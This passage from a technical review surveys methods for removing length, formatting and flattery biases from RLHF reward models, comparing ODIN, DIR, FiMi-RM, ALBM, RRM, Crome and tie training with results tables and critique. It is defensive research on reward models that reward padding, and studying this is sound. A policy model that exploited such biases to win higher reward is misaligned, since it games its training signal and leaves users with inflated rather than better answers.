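Shinoda and colleagues stress that CIRM avoids the trade-off seen in RM-Bench, where the other corrections gained on the hard split and lost on the easy one. It does, but mostly because it changes too little to correct the bias fully. GRM's gap between the two splits narrowed from 41.0 points to 38.6, and FsfairX's widened slightly, from 38.6 to 39.9. When FsfairX labelled preference pairs, it still chose the longer answer 63.4% of the time.

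Language models trained on the relabelled data nevertheless did a little better. Across two language models and two reward models, the length-controlled win rate rose by between 0.4 and 4.4 points, and the ordinary win rate rose in three of the four cases. It isn't clear that less bias caused these gains. With Llama 3 8B and FsfairX, leaving the 100 exclamation-mark neurons out of the correction lowered the length-controlled win rate by 2.4 points, as much as leaving out the 1,000 length neurons did. Exclamation marks are unlikely to matter that much, so differences of this size may be mostly noise between training runs.

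### Regression and probe under best-of-64

Papers by Lamparth and colleagues and by Fein and colleagues compare the regression and the probe directly. The two papers report the same experiment, and Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both, so the comparison comes from the people who developed the probe.

They had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each prompt, then selected the answer that each of five reward models scored highest. They fitted both corrections on 293 AlpacaEval prompts and tested them on another 512. For GSM8K, they used 512 prompts for fitting and 807 for testing. They built new probes for AlpacaEval from the two longest and two shortest answers to each prompt. They applied both corrections at full strength and didn't tune the regression for each reward model.

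In the AlpacaEval results below, correlations between length and score are calculated within each prompt and then averaged across prompts. Each win rate is how often the answers chosen by the corrected reward model beat those chosen by the original, adjusted for length, so 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, regression | Correlation, probe | Win rate, regression | Win rate, probe |
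|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

In this experiment, the regression cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size within prompts rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The probe reduced the within-prompt average to 0.035 and improved the win rate for four of the five models. All of these gains except DeBERTa's were below two points.

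Both corrections made the Allen AI model worse, and the probe did more harm than the regression even though it brought the correlation almost to zero. The model already gave longer answers slightly lower scores. The corrections may have hurt because this mild preference for shorter answers was partly justified, since a small language model may ramble when it writes at length. The researchers tested only one correction strength. Testing weaker ones would help to show whether the correction went too far or removed useful information.

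On GSM8K a program can check the answers, so the results don't depend on a judge.

| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, regression | Correlation, probe | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, regression | Accuracy, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.297 | +0.015 | −0.005 | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | +0.030 | +0.146 | +0.001 | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
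| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | +0.022 | +0.112 | −0.007 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | −0.005 | +0.134 | −0.008 | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | −0.024 | +0.074 | −0.013 | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

Here the regression raised the average size of the correlation from 0.076 to 0.096 and made it positive for every model, whereas on AlpacaEval the correlation had mostly turned negative. This is probably because harder problems have longer solutions with lower scores, so the fitted curve falls with length and subtracting it gives longer solutions a bonus.

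The probe reduced the average correlation to 0.007. Mean accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but DeBERTa accounts for the whole gain. The four newer models averaged 69.4% both before and after, unsurprisingly, since their correlations were already close to zero. The regression lowered their average accuracy by about one point, mainly because the Allen AI model lost 3.6 points.

The probe did better in this comparison, but that doesn't establish that working inside the network is better than adjusting the scores. The researchers built the probe from long and short answers to the same prompts, but fitted the regression across all prompts. That difference alone could explain much of the result. A fairer comparison would use a regression fitted within prompts, and Lamparth and colleagues recommend centring a correction on each prompt.

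In the earlier example with two explanations and two essays, the pooled fit made the bias worse. Subtracting each prompt's average length and average score before fitting gives a slope of −0.24 per 100 words. Removing that slope raises the scores of longer answers relative to shorter ones and brings the two scores in each pair within 0.08 of each other. Like the AlpacaEval probe, this method assumes that longer and shorter answers to the same prompt are equally good on average, so a developer would still have to measure quality to choose the strength of the correction.

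## Separating the feature while training the reward model

Developers who train their own reward models can correct the bias earlier by changing the training loss, not the preference data, so that the score doesn't depend on length. The published methods differ mainly in how much of the link between length and preference they treat as bias. Most treat all of it as bias, while a few let the prompt determine how much length should count. The second approach makes more sense in principle, but few experiments have compared the two.

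### Absorbing length in a separate output

An early approach was to train a second scorer to pick up the bias, then discard it. *ODIN* describes a 2023 version by Shen and colleagues that uses a smaller reward model for the biases and a larger one for the true reward. Training adds the two scores before computing the Bradley-Terry loss, and reinforcement learning uses only the larger model. The method is called "product of experts" because adding the scores multiplies the odds that each model gives.

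Once the small model gives longer answers higher scores, it works like the length term in the DPO loss, making the larger model learn more from pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred. Training sets the size of this effect, whereas in DPO the developer chooses it by hand.

ODIN replaces the two models with two outputs on one network. Call the quality output Q, the length output S and the number of tokens L. The loss has three parts:

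- Ranking: −log σ(Q(winner) + S(winner) − Q(loser) − S(loser))
- Length: |correlation of Q and L| − correlation of S and L
- Separation: |w_Q · w_S|, where w_Q and w_S are the weights that produce each output from the network's last layer

The ranking part trains the sum of the two outputs to predict the labels. The length part shrinks as Q's correlation with length approaches zero and S's approaches one. The separation part makes the two outputs depend on perpendicular directions in the last layer. Training could minimise the separation part by setting w_Q to zero, which would leave Q useless, so ODIN normalises both sets of weights to prevent this. After training, the developer discards S.

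This loss rests on the same assumption as full adjustment, so it removes from Q both the bias and the part of quality that varies with length. It also pools correlations across prompts, because each training batch mixes answers to many of them.

The ODIN paper tested the method on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked, using Vicuna-7B as the starting point for both the reward model and the policy. The rank correlation between reward score and response length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

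The ODIN paper trained many policies with different settings, had GPT-4 compare each one's answers with the starting model's, and plotted the scores against answer length. GPT-4 tends to favor long answers, so methods are best compared at the same length. ODIN's best policies scored higher than the others at every length from 210 tokens upwards (the starting model averaged 220), with both PPO and a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. The search over settings was larger for the uncorrected reward model and included length penalties and caps on the reward. A length penalty alone helped less than ODIN did, although it was tested in fewer runs.

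Eight students also compared ODIN's policies with length-penalised policies whose answers were about as long, using 60 prompts for each comparison. They preferred ODIN's policies at all three lengths tested, by a wider margin at the longer lengths.

### Making the score independent of length

Zero correlation is a weak requirement. A reward model could favour both very short and very long answers, and its scores would still have no correlation with length. Wang and colleagues therefore penalise any difference between the scores of short and long answers, not just a difference in trend. They sort the answers into 10 to 30 bins by length and add a term for every pair of bins:

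loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ × sum of MMD(scores in one bin, scores in the other)

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. It is calculated by finding the smooth function whose average differs most between them and squaring that difference. With a suitable set of functions, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical.

The unconditional version of this penalty compares all the answers in one bin with all those in another, while the conditional version compares winners only with winners and losers with losers. Suppose 60% of long answers and 40% of short ones won. The unconditional penalty pushes both groups toward the same scores, but under the conditional penalty, long answers can still have a higher average because more of them are winners.

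Wang and colleagues compared both versions of their method with a length penalty. They trained 60 policies with their method and 56 with an uncorrected reward model, and most of the 56 used a penalty. All started from Llama 3 8B. Both versions had a better trade-off between length and win rate. However, the strongest penalty they tried was 0.001. If they counted length in tokens, that is only 0.1 points per 100 tokens, about a quarter of the strength of Huang and colleagues' fixed penalty of 0.001 per character. A larger penalty might therefore have closed some of the gap.

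A test on review classification shows the risk of over-correction more clearly. The researchers filtered three sets of reviews so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food, then trained models to label reviews as positive or negative. The table gives averages over three concepts. Accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the concept, and bias is how much the concept itself shifts the predicted label in one direction, so zero is ideal.

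| Reviews | Uncorrected: accuracy, bias | Unconditional: accuracy, bias | Conditional: accuracy, bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1%, 13.9 | 97.7%, 3.8 | 98.6%, 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9%, 18.2 | 88.0%, 11.7 | 57.6%, 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0%, 9.9 | 65.3%, 2.3 | 82.4%, 1.8 |

The conditional penalty removed the most bias in all three cases. But on the IMDB reviews it cut accuracy by 16 points, to not much better than guessing, so it evidently removed information about sentiment too. The unconditional penalty removed less bias there but raised accuracy by 14 points, so choosing a model by bias alone would have meant choosing the less accurate one.

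Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Like the MMD penalty, it can detect curved relationships as well as straight ones. Their method, DIR, doesn't need exact lengths. It needs only a label for each pair that records whether the winner was the longer answer. Each training step has two stages:

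1. Train a small classifier to predict this label from the difference between the network's activations for the two answers.
2. Train the reward model to predict the preferences while making its activations less useful to the classifier.

The penalty in the second stage compares how well the classifier predicts a pair's own label with how well it predicts labels taken from other pairs in the batch. If the activations contain no information about which answer is longer, the classifier predicts both equally well and the penalty is zero.

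On RM-Bench, DIR reduced the correlation between score and length only from 0.533 to 0.468, although the method aims at independence. The correlation is calculated across many prompts, so much of it may come from differences between prompts, which DIR doesn't target and which don't affect optimisation. This would also explain why the uncorrected model had such a high correlation even though the winners in its training data were shorter on average than the losers. Li and colleagues instead conclude that ordinary training produces a preference for length even from such data.

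A test on formatting is easier to interpret because it compares the same answer with and without the feature. Li and colleagues added a small number of training pairs in which the answer with bold text or a list always won. An ordinary reward model trained on this data preferred the bold version 89.0% of the time and the list 92.5% of the time. DIR reduced these figures to 51.2% and 52.0%. Accuracy rose on three of the four parts of RewardBench and fell from 98.3% to 93.0% on the fourth.

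They also trained Llama 3.1 8B with PPO against the length-corrected reward model and tested it on nine benchmarks. It scored 66.2% on average, compared with 62.8% for the baseline. About three-quarters of this gain came from TriviaQA, where the baseline scored only 32.6% and DIR scored 55.9%. On the other eight benchmarks the average gain was 0.9 points. DIR's answers were also shorter (679 tokens versus 754), and 54.3% of the time a judge preferred them to the baseline's answers.

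All of these methods require the developer to name the feature. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to do without this by splitting the network's representation of an answer into two parts. A "causal" part of 128 numbers sets the reward. A "non-causal" part of 512 numbers is supposed to hold everything irrelevant, such as length and flattery. The loss combines several aims:

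- The causal part must predict the preferences, under a penalty on how much information it carries.
- The two parts together must be enough to reconstruct the original representation, so that neither can simply go blank.
- A second predictor, the adversary, learns to predict the preferences from the non-causal part. Training reverses its gradient before it reaches the rest of the network, which removes whatever the adversary finds useful.

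The reasoning behind this design has a gap, because nothing in the loss distinguishes a spurious predictor from a genuine one. This is the same identification problem as before. If annotators favour long answers, length helps to predict their choices, so the adversary can use it. Training then pushes length out of the non-causal part, and the reconstruction term encourages the causal part to keep it. Only the limit on information counters this, and it also restricts useful information.

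The results are nevertheless good, and Yang and colleagues repeated every experiment three times. After PPO on maths problems, the policy trained with the factored reward model answered 74.0% correctly, compared with 67.8% for one trained with an ordinary reward model. InfoRM, an earlier method that limits information but has no adversary, reached 48.0%, largely because its policy often failed to give a final answer in the required format. On dialogue, a judge preferred the factored model's policy 54.8% of the time and the ordinary model's policy 12.1% of the time.

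The evidence that reducing length bias caused these gains is weaker. The factored model's average score hardly changed with length, while the other reward models' scores fell for longer solutions. But this test compared solutions to different problems, and harder problems tend to have longer solutions. DIR and the factored model also performed better than ordinary reward models when researchers inserted flattering phrases into the training data.

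### Fitting the curve first

Zhao and colleagues argue that a correction should start by finding the shape of the bias. The small network they used to trace how reward rises with length is part of a training method called FiMi-RM:

1. Train an ordinary reward model for about half of the training steps, so that it acquires the bias.
2. Freeze it and train the small network to predict its scores from length alone. This network has about 6,400 parameters, compared with billions in the reward model.
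3. Resume training the reward model with an extra loss, the absolute correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. Switch between the two networks every eight steps, so that the curve keeps up as the bias changes.

The second stage is cheap, so a full run took 32 minutes instead of 43.

Zhao and colleagues trained on Anthropic's dialogue preferences. The Qwen-based model's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on held-out pairs in which the longer answer was preferred, and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on those in which the shorter answer was preferred. Overall accuracy barely changed. They note that the drop doesn't show that the model got worse at judging answers, because a model that always chose the longer answer would get every pair in the first group right.

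The table gives length-controlled win rates against the starting model, for answers chosen by best-of-8 and for models trained with DPO on the reward model's labels.

| Reward model | Best-of-8, Qwen | Best-of-8, Gemma | DPO, Qwen | DPO, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 68.3% | 62.9% | 58.6% | 57.4% |
| Length penalty | 69.2% | 62.7% | 57.7% | 57.8% |
| ODIN | 71.4% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 58.0% |
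| FiMi-RM | 72.6% | 66.7% | 62.2% | 59.5% |

FiMi-RM had the highest length-controlled and ordinary win rates in all four settings. With GRPO, it raised the length-controlled win rate from 58.8% to 67.4% while shortening answers from 1,285 characters to 999.

The curve seems to matter less than one would expect from the argument for it. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the small network with a straight line, the win rate for best-of-8 with Qwen was 71.7%, less than a point below the full method. With a polynomial, it was 67.1%, which is worse than with no correction. They report no repeat runs, so it's hard to say whether the curve beats the line. Dropping the alternation in the third stage lowered the win rate by 1.4 points, so the training schedule may matter as much as the shape of the curve.

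However well it traces the curve, FiMi-RM also treats everything that length predicts as bias, a limitation that Zhao and colleagues acknowledge.

### Letting the prompt decide how much length counts

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, keep ODIN's two outputs but don't discard the length one. Their method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), adds a third output that reads only the prompt and produces a weight for length:

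score(x, y) = Q(x, y) + weight(x) × S(x, y)

Suppose a short answer has a quality score of 2.2 and a length score of 0.4, while a long one has 2.0 and 1.4. If the user asks for a date and the weight on length is 0.1, the short answer scores higher, 2.24 to 2.14. If the user asks for a detailed explanation and the weight is 0.5, the long answer scores higher, 2.7 to 2.4.

The loss includes ODIN's length and separation terms, and the ranking term uses the combined score. Another term trains Q and S to predict the preferences separately. The extra outputs make scoring an answer only 0.75% slower.

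Bu and colleagues compared ALBM with ODIN and with balancing the training pairs for length. They trained Vicuna-7B reward models on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, and used PPO to train a policy against each reward model. GPT-4o then compared each policy's answers with those of the policy trained on the uncorrected reward model. "Failure" in the table means that the reward model scored the losing answer higher.

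| Reward model | Accuracy | Failure, longer answer won | Failure, shorter answer won | Policy's answer length (tokens) | Policy wins | Policy loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 | – | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 | 25% | 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 | 28% | 31% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 | 37% | 28% |

In these experiments, mentioned earlier, both older corrections more than doubled the failure rate where annotators had chosen the longer answer. ALBM raised it much less, was slightly more accurate overall than the uncorrected model, and produced the only policy that won more often than it lost. That policy's answers were shorter than the uncorrected policy's, so any bias GPT-4o has toward longer answers would have counted against it.

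Two things weaken the comparison of reward models. First, Bu and colleagues call the pairs "length-sensitive" if the longer answer won and "length-neutral" if the shorter one did, which wrongly suggests that the pairs are split by kind of prompt. Second, as with FiMi-RM, any model that stops using length as a shortcut will fail more often where the longer answer won, even if its judgment of quality is perfect.

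Overall accuracy has a similar problem. Judging from the uncorrected model's figures, the longer answer won about 59% of the pairs. A program that always chose the longer answer would therefore have been about as accurate as the model trained on balanced data, and more accurate than ODIN. On labels like these, a correction can lower accuracy just by removing the annotators' bias from the model.

The policy comparison avoids this problem, but it was small. Bu and colleagues' win rates for the two groups of prompts are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that each group had only 50 prompts. If so, ALBM's overall win rate was nine points higher than its loss rate, with a standard error of about eight points. Its advantage over ODIN comes entirely from the prompts where annotators had chosen the longer answer. ALBM won 40% of these and lost 30%, while ODIN won 26% and lost 40%. On the other prompts,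 both methods had win rates eight points higher than their loss rates.

Bu and colleagues also tested whether ALBM gives length a different weight depending on the topic. They lengthened or shortened the preferred and rejected answers to posts from four online forums, covering academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. The effect on ALBM's choices matched the forums' preferences for length more closely than the effect on ODIN's choices did. Four forums are too few to establish much, but the test examines the mechanism directly.

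ALBM learns its weights from the same labels that contain the bias. If annotators reward padding mainly on open-ended questions, the model will learn to reward it there too. A large weight on a prompt may therefore reflect either useful length or the annotators' bias toward padding.

Response-conditioned training (Rc-BT), which Cai and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead adds a length instruction to the prompt and trains the reward model to score the same answer lower if it breaks the instruction. Since the answer doesn't change, its content can't explain the difference in score. This makes length a legitimate factor in the score when the user has asked for a particular length, but it doesn't directly show how much extra words are worth when the user hasn't.

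### Why ODIN's results differ

The case for keeping some of the length signal depends partly on how badly ODIN does without it, and its results vary between studies. ODIN did well in its developers' tests. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, it raised the length-controlled win rate in all four settings, though usually by less than a point. In Bu and colleagues' experiments, its reward model lost more than four points of accuracy, and its policy did slightly worse than the uncorrected one.

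The reported accuracies offer a clue, because they show roughly how often each reward model chose the longer of two answers.

| Test | Annotators | Uncorrected | ODIN | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN's own (OpenAssistant) | 66% | 78% | 73% | – |
| Zhao and colleagues (Anthropic dialogues) | 58% | 65% | 63% | 57% (FiMi-RM) |
| Bu and colleagues (WebGPT) | 59% | 74% | 48% | 60% (ALBM) |

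In its developers' own test, ODIN's pooled correlation with length was almost zero, yet it still chose the longer answer more often than annotators did. On WebGPT, it chose the longer answer much less often than they did. So ODIN made a small correction in two of the tests and a very large one in the third. (The annotators' share isn't a target, since they may have a length bias themselves, but it is a useful point of reference.)

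The first and third tests both used Vicuna-7B, so the base model can't explain their different results. The data differed, and the implementations may have too. The tests also differed in how they chose policies to compare. The ODIN paper searched over many runs and compared policies with similar answer lengths. Bu and colleagues compared policies at the same training step, when ODIN's answers were 55 tokens shorter than the uncorrected policy's. A judge biased toward long answers would have marked ODIN down in Bu and colleagues' comparison but not in the ODIN paper's.

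Conditioning on the prompt is probably a less crude correction than discarding length altogether, because a method that can weight length differently on each prompt should be able to keep its influence where it is useful. ALBM's reward models were more accurate than both ODIN's and the balanced ones in all five settings that Bu and colleagues tried, which included two other datasets and two other base models. But a model can gain accuracy by sharing the annotators' bias, and on both of the other base models ALBM was less accurate than the uncorrected reward model.

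The policy results come from one base model and one dataset, with no repeat runs. Bu and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that not every model and dataset leads to exaggerated length, so their results apply to those that do.

Li and colleagues independently re-tested ALBM, with inconclusive results. Policies trained against it averaged 1.1 points above the baseline across the nine benchmarks with one starting model and 2.0 points above with the other. The bias-only expert gained 0.3 and 2.2 points, respectively. On Llama 3.1, ALBM's gain again came entirely from TriviaQA, without which its average was 1.2 points below the baseline's.

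These methods might also make the policy overconfident or move the bias to another feature. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to rule this out.

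## Retraining on debiased preference data

The methods in the previous section leave the preference pairs alone and change what the network learns from them. A developer can instead keep ordinary training and change the pairs, by dropping some, adding others or giving them different weights. One question will serve as an example throughout: how long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk? (About ten minutes.)

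### Balancing lengths

Singhal and colleagues tried the simplest version in 2023. They grouped preference pairs by the difference in length between winner and loser, in steps of 10 tokens, then dropped pairs at random until each difference was equally common in both directions. For example, if 600 winners were 20 tokens longer than their losers and 400 were 20 tokens shorter, they would drop 200 of the 600. Each remaining pair with a longer winner would then be offset by a pair, usually from another prompt, whose winner was shorter by the same amount.

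Dropping a third of the longer answers' wins multiplies their odds of winning by two-thirds, whatever the answers contain. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of those odds, so a reward model that fits the balanced data perfectly lowers the longer answer's score relative to the shorter one's by 0.41. Balancing therefore applies full adjustment to the labels and makes the same assumption as full adjustment. If the longer answers won 60% of the time because they contained more, the retrained model will penalise length by 0.41 at equal quality.

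In practice the results varied widely between datasets. The correlations below are between length and score among eight answers to the same prompt.

| Dataset | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, balanced | Correlation, original | Correlation, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human choices) | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack Exchange (upvotes) | 70.0% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD (synthetic dialogues) | 80.0% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

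On WebGPT, the balanced model was 52.6% accurate, while always picking the longer answer would get 55.7%. Some of that loss may come only from removing the annotators' length bias, as in Bu and colleagues' later test of balancing. But the model's accuracy was close to guessing, so it had learned little to replace length.

Balancing RLCD by length hardly changed the correlation between length and reward. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models' most confident predictions, right or wrong, tend to follow length, and they suspect that a small set of easy pairs leads the model to rely on length even after balancing. Alternatively, the model may have learned to recognize useful content. RLCD's preferred responses come from a language model told to be helpful and its rejected ones from a model told to be unhelpful, so useful content may correlate with length even when length alone no longer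 predicts the label.

Results for the policies were similarly mixed across datasets. On Stack Exchange, PPO with the debiased reward model produced answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 257 for ordinary PPO, and simulated annotators preferred its answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, they preferred its answers 44% of the time.

### Pairing answers with the wrong prompts

Balancing works only for a feature the developer can count. Singhal and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't use length. They paired a losing answer with a winning answer to a different prompt and labelled the on-topic answer as the winner. The correlation with length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43 on all three datasets, and accuracy didn't fall on any of them.

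Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, turned this idea into a full method, robust reward model training. For each prompt they take its own two answers and four answers borrowed from two other prompts, then label pairs by three rules:

- If both answers belong to the prompt, keep the original label.
- If only one belongs, it wins.
- If neither belongs, the pair is a tie.

For the egg question, "About ten minutes" is labeled better than a long, neatly formatted guide to mortgages, even if the guide won the comparison for its own question. The guide and a one-line answer about tides are labeled a tie, since both are off topic. Features that winning answers tend to share, such as bold text or a stock opening phrase, now also appear in losing and tied answers, without anyone having to identify those features first.

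The rules produce 14 extra pairs for each original one, and most are too easy for a reward model to learn anything from. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary reward model on half of the extra pairs and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. With the 700,000 original pairs, the total was 2.4 million pairs.

The researchers trained an ordinary reward model on the original data and another, RRM, on the enlarged data. They used each to label answers from Gemma 2 9B, then ran DPO on the labels. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 was 33.46% with the ordinary reward model and 52.49% with RRM. The win rate without length control rose much less, from 41.07% to 43.31%, while answers shrank from 2,416 characters to 1,723. The researchers also planted a bias by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the winning answers in the training data. Best-of-N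 with RRM picked answers with that opening less often than best-of-N with the ordinary model.

Retraining on the debiased data raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%, but lowered accuracy on reasoning from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that maths and code suffer less from such artefacts. The labelling rules may also have contributed, because they treat everything that doesn't depend on the prompt as an artefact, including some aspects of quality. For example, they label two off-topic proofs a tie even if only one shows its working clearly.

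The method could also, in theory, fail to remove length bias. The original pairs keep their labels, so length still predicts the winner when both answers are on topic, and optimisation mostly compares on-topic answers. A flexible network could therefore learn to reward length only in on-topic answers. RRM evidently didn't learn this to any great extent, since the answers it chose in best-of-64 averaged 1,770 characters, compared with 2,992 for the ordinary model.

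### Rewriting answers

By rewriting an answer, a developer can try to change one property at a time, whereas answers borrowed from other prompts differ in many ways at once. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, started from 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer had been preferred and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the meaning, while others kept the length but made the content worse, for example by removing a detail.

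Suppose the reward model prefers A to B:

- A: "Boiling an egg is a simple process that many people enjoy. For a firm yolk, boil it for about ten minutes."
- B: "Ten minutes, then straight into cold water."

Suppose a reward model prefers answer A to answer B on a question about boiling an egg. GPT-4o-mini shortens A to "Boil it for about ten minutes." If the reward model then prefers B to the shortened A, it had preferred A for its length, and a new training pair labels B as better than the shortened A. A second pair labels A as better than a version of A that is just as long but says only to boil the egg "for a while".

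Kim and colleagues classed a pair as length-biased when more than half of the length changes reversed the reward model's choice, which was true of 47% of pairs. The rewrites gave them about 412,000 new training pairs. A 3-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO using the retrained reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 37.18% against Llama 2 7B, compared with 18.97% using the original reward model. Its ordinary win rate also rose, from 28.45% to 32.55%, and its answers were about half as long.

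The reward model's own results are much weaker. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3% on pairs where people had chosen a much shorter answer, but fell from 71.8% to 49.1% on RewardBench's chat questions. Its RewardBench average rose from 48.6% to 50.6%. One would expect these scores if the model had stopped using length and had few other signals of quality to use. It's therefore unclear why the policy improved so much. Shorter answers alone can't explain it, because a policy trained with ODIN in the same set-up wrote even shorter answers and had a length-controlled win rate of only 12.2%.

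The labels are another weak point. The annotators chose the longer answer, but the judgment that B is better than the shortened A comes from the reward model being corrected. If the shortening removed something useful, the new pair wrongly reverses the annotators' choice.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Crome. Crome asks a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) what determines the quality of an answer to the question, such as accuracy or clarity. The model then rewrites the answer to be better or worse in one of those respects, rather than for length or style. The original and the rewrite form a causal pair. For example, changing "about ten minutes" to "about three minutes" gives a pair in which the original is preferred.

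Crome then places the same two answers under an unrelated question, say about mortgages, and labels them a tie. These neutral pairs deal with side effects of the rewriting. If the clearer version of an answer also came out longer, the causal pair rewards both clarity and length, while the neutral pair teaches the model that the extra length is worth nothing by itself. For a tie in which the scores differ by d, the loss is

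−½ × [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

which is smallest when d is zero.

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with RRM and ordinary training on the same preference data. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for reward models based on Gemma 2 9B that read both answers together.

| Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
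| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

RRM slightly improved reasoning here, so the drop in its developers' own test isn't inevitable. Crome's lead over RRM comes almost entirely from safety and reasoning, where Gemini's rewrites may have added information about quality that the original data lacked. Reduced bias therefore may not explain all of the gain. reWordBench is a more direct test, because it alters prompts and answers in ways that shouldn't change the ranking, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. Crome did best on 21 of the 23 kinds of change. When each reward model chose the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 44.8% of the time and the ordinary model's 21.9% of the time.

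### Training on ties

RRM and Crome construct ties from irrelevant answers. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) studies ties between good answers and proves why they help. The theory covers DPO with a reward that is a weighted sum of features, only some of which determine quality.

Take one feature of each kind. Let q be the winner's lead over the loser in quality, s its lead in the spurious feature, and a and b the weights that training gives to the two. As long as score gaps stay small, training settles where

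a × E[q²] + b × E[qs] = E[q]

a × E[qs] + b × E[s²] = E[s]

Here E is an average over the training pairs, and the weights are in units of 2/β. Suppose E[q²] and E[s²] are 1, E[qs] is 0.5, E[q] is 0.8 and E[s] is 0.6. Then a is 0.67 and b is 0.27, so the model rewards the spurious feature. More data of the same kind won't help, because the averages stay the same. (The weight b does vanish if E[s] is exactly what the link with quality predicts. This happens when labellers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula on quality alone.)

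Adding ties with the winner chosen by coin flip increases only the E[s²] term, because q is zero in a tie and the random label makes s average out to zero. With as many ties as ordinary pairs, and spurious differences of the same size, that term doubles. The weight on quality, a, rises to 0.74, and the spurious weight, b, falls by more than half to 0.11.

"About ten minutes" and "Great question! About ten minutes" are equally useful answers. If the model scores the flattering version two points higher, a label favoring that version gives the pair a gradient weight of 0.12, while a label favoring the plain version gives it 0.88. When a coin flip decides each label, this difference in weight closes the score gap over many flips.

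*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (2026), a post by the same researchers, describes a test in which a small Llama model had to recommend one of two hotels. The better hotel depended on price, distance, star rating and amenities, but in the training data these correlated almost perfectly with irrelevant details such as the street number. After ordinary DPO, accuracy was 92% on hotels like those in training and 64% on hotels where the correlation was reversed. When the researchers added ties with large differences in the irrelevant details, amounting to 30% of the data, accuracy on the reversed hotels rose to 87% and accuracy on the others stayed at 92%. Ties with small differences in those details raised accuracy on the reversed hotels only to 77%.

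A developer who can't measure the spurious features can still pick useful ties. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) choose the ties where the trained model's scores differ most, because a tie that the model already scores equally provides no training signal. With 500 ties chosen this way, accuracy under reversed correlations was 92.1% on a hotel task, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. On a task where the safer answer usually had more emojis in training, accuracy was 68.4% with the chosen ties and 59.3% with random ones.

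In all of these tasks, the researchers could construct ties between answers of equal or nearly equal quality. With ordinary answers, somebody has to judge whether two are equally good, and how to do this reliably is still an open problem. Small errors in either direction do little harm, but errors that consistently favour one kind of answer do. A labeller who prefers longer answers will call two answers equal when the longer one is slightly worse, and training on such ties preserves the bias.

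### Reweighting pairs by their measured effect

*Patterning in Practice* takes the opposite approach and adds no data. Wang and colleagues measure how each existing pair affects the bias, then change its weight:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, in this case Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs.
2. Sample many slightly altered versions of the trained network, and record the loss of each on every training pair and on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard splits. If a pair's loss rises and falls with the loss on the hard split, giving that pair more weight should improve hard accuracy.
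3. Calculate the smallest changes in weight that should worsen the easy split and improve the other two in chosen proportions.
4. Retrain with the new weights. Where a weight comes out negative, as it did for 5.3% of pairs, swap the winner and the loser.

The gain of 14.2 points on the hard split, mentioned earlier, hides large differences between subjects.

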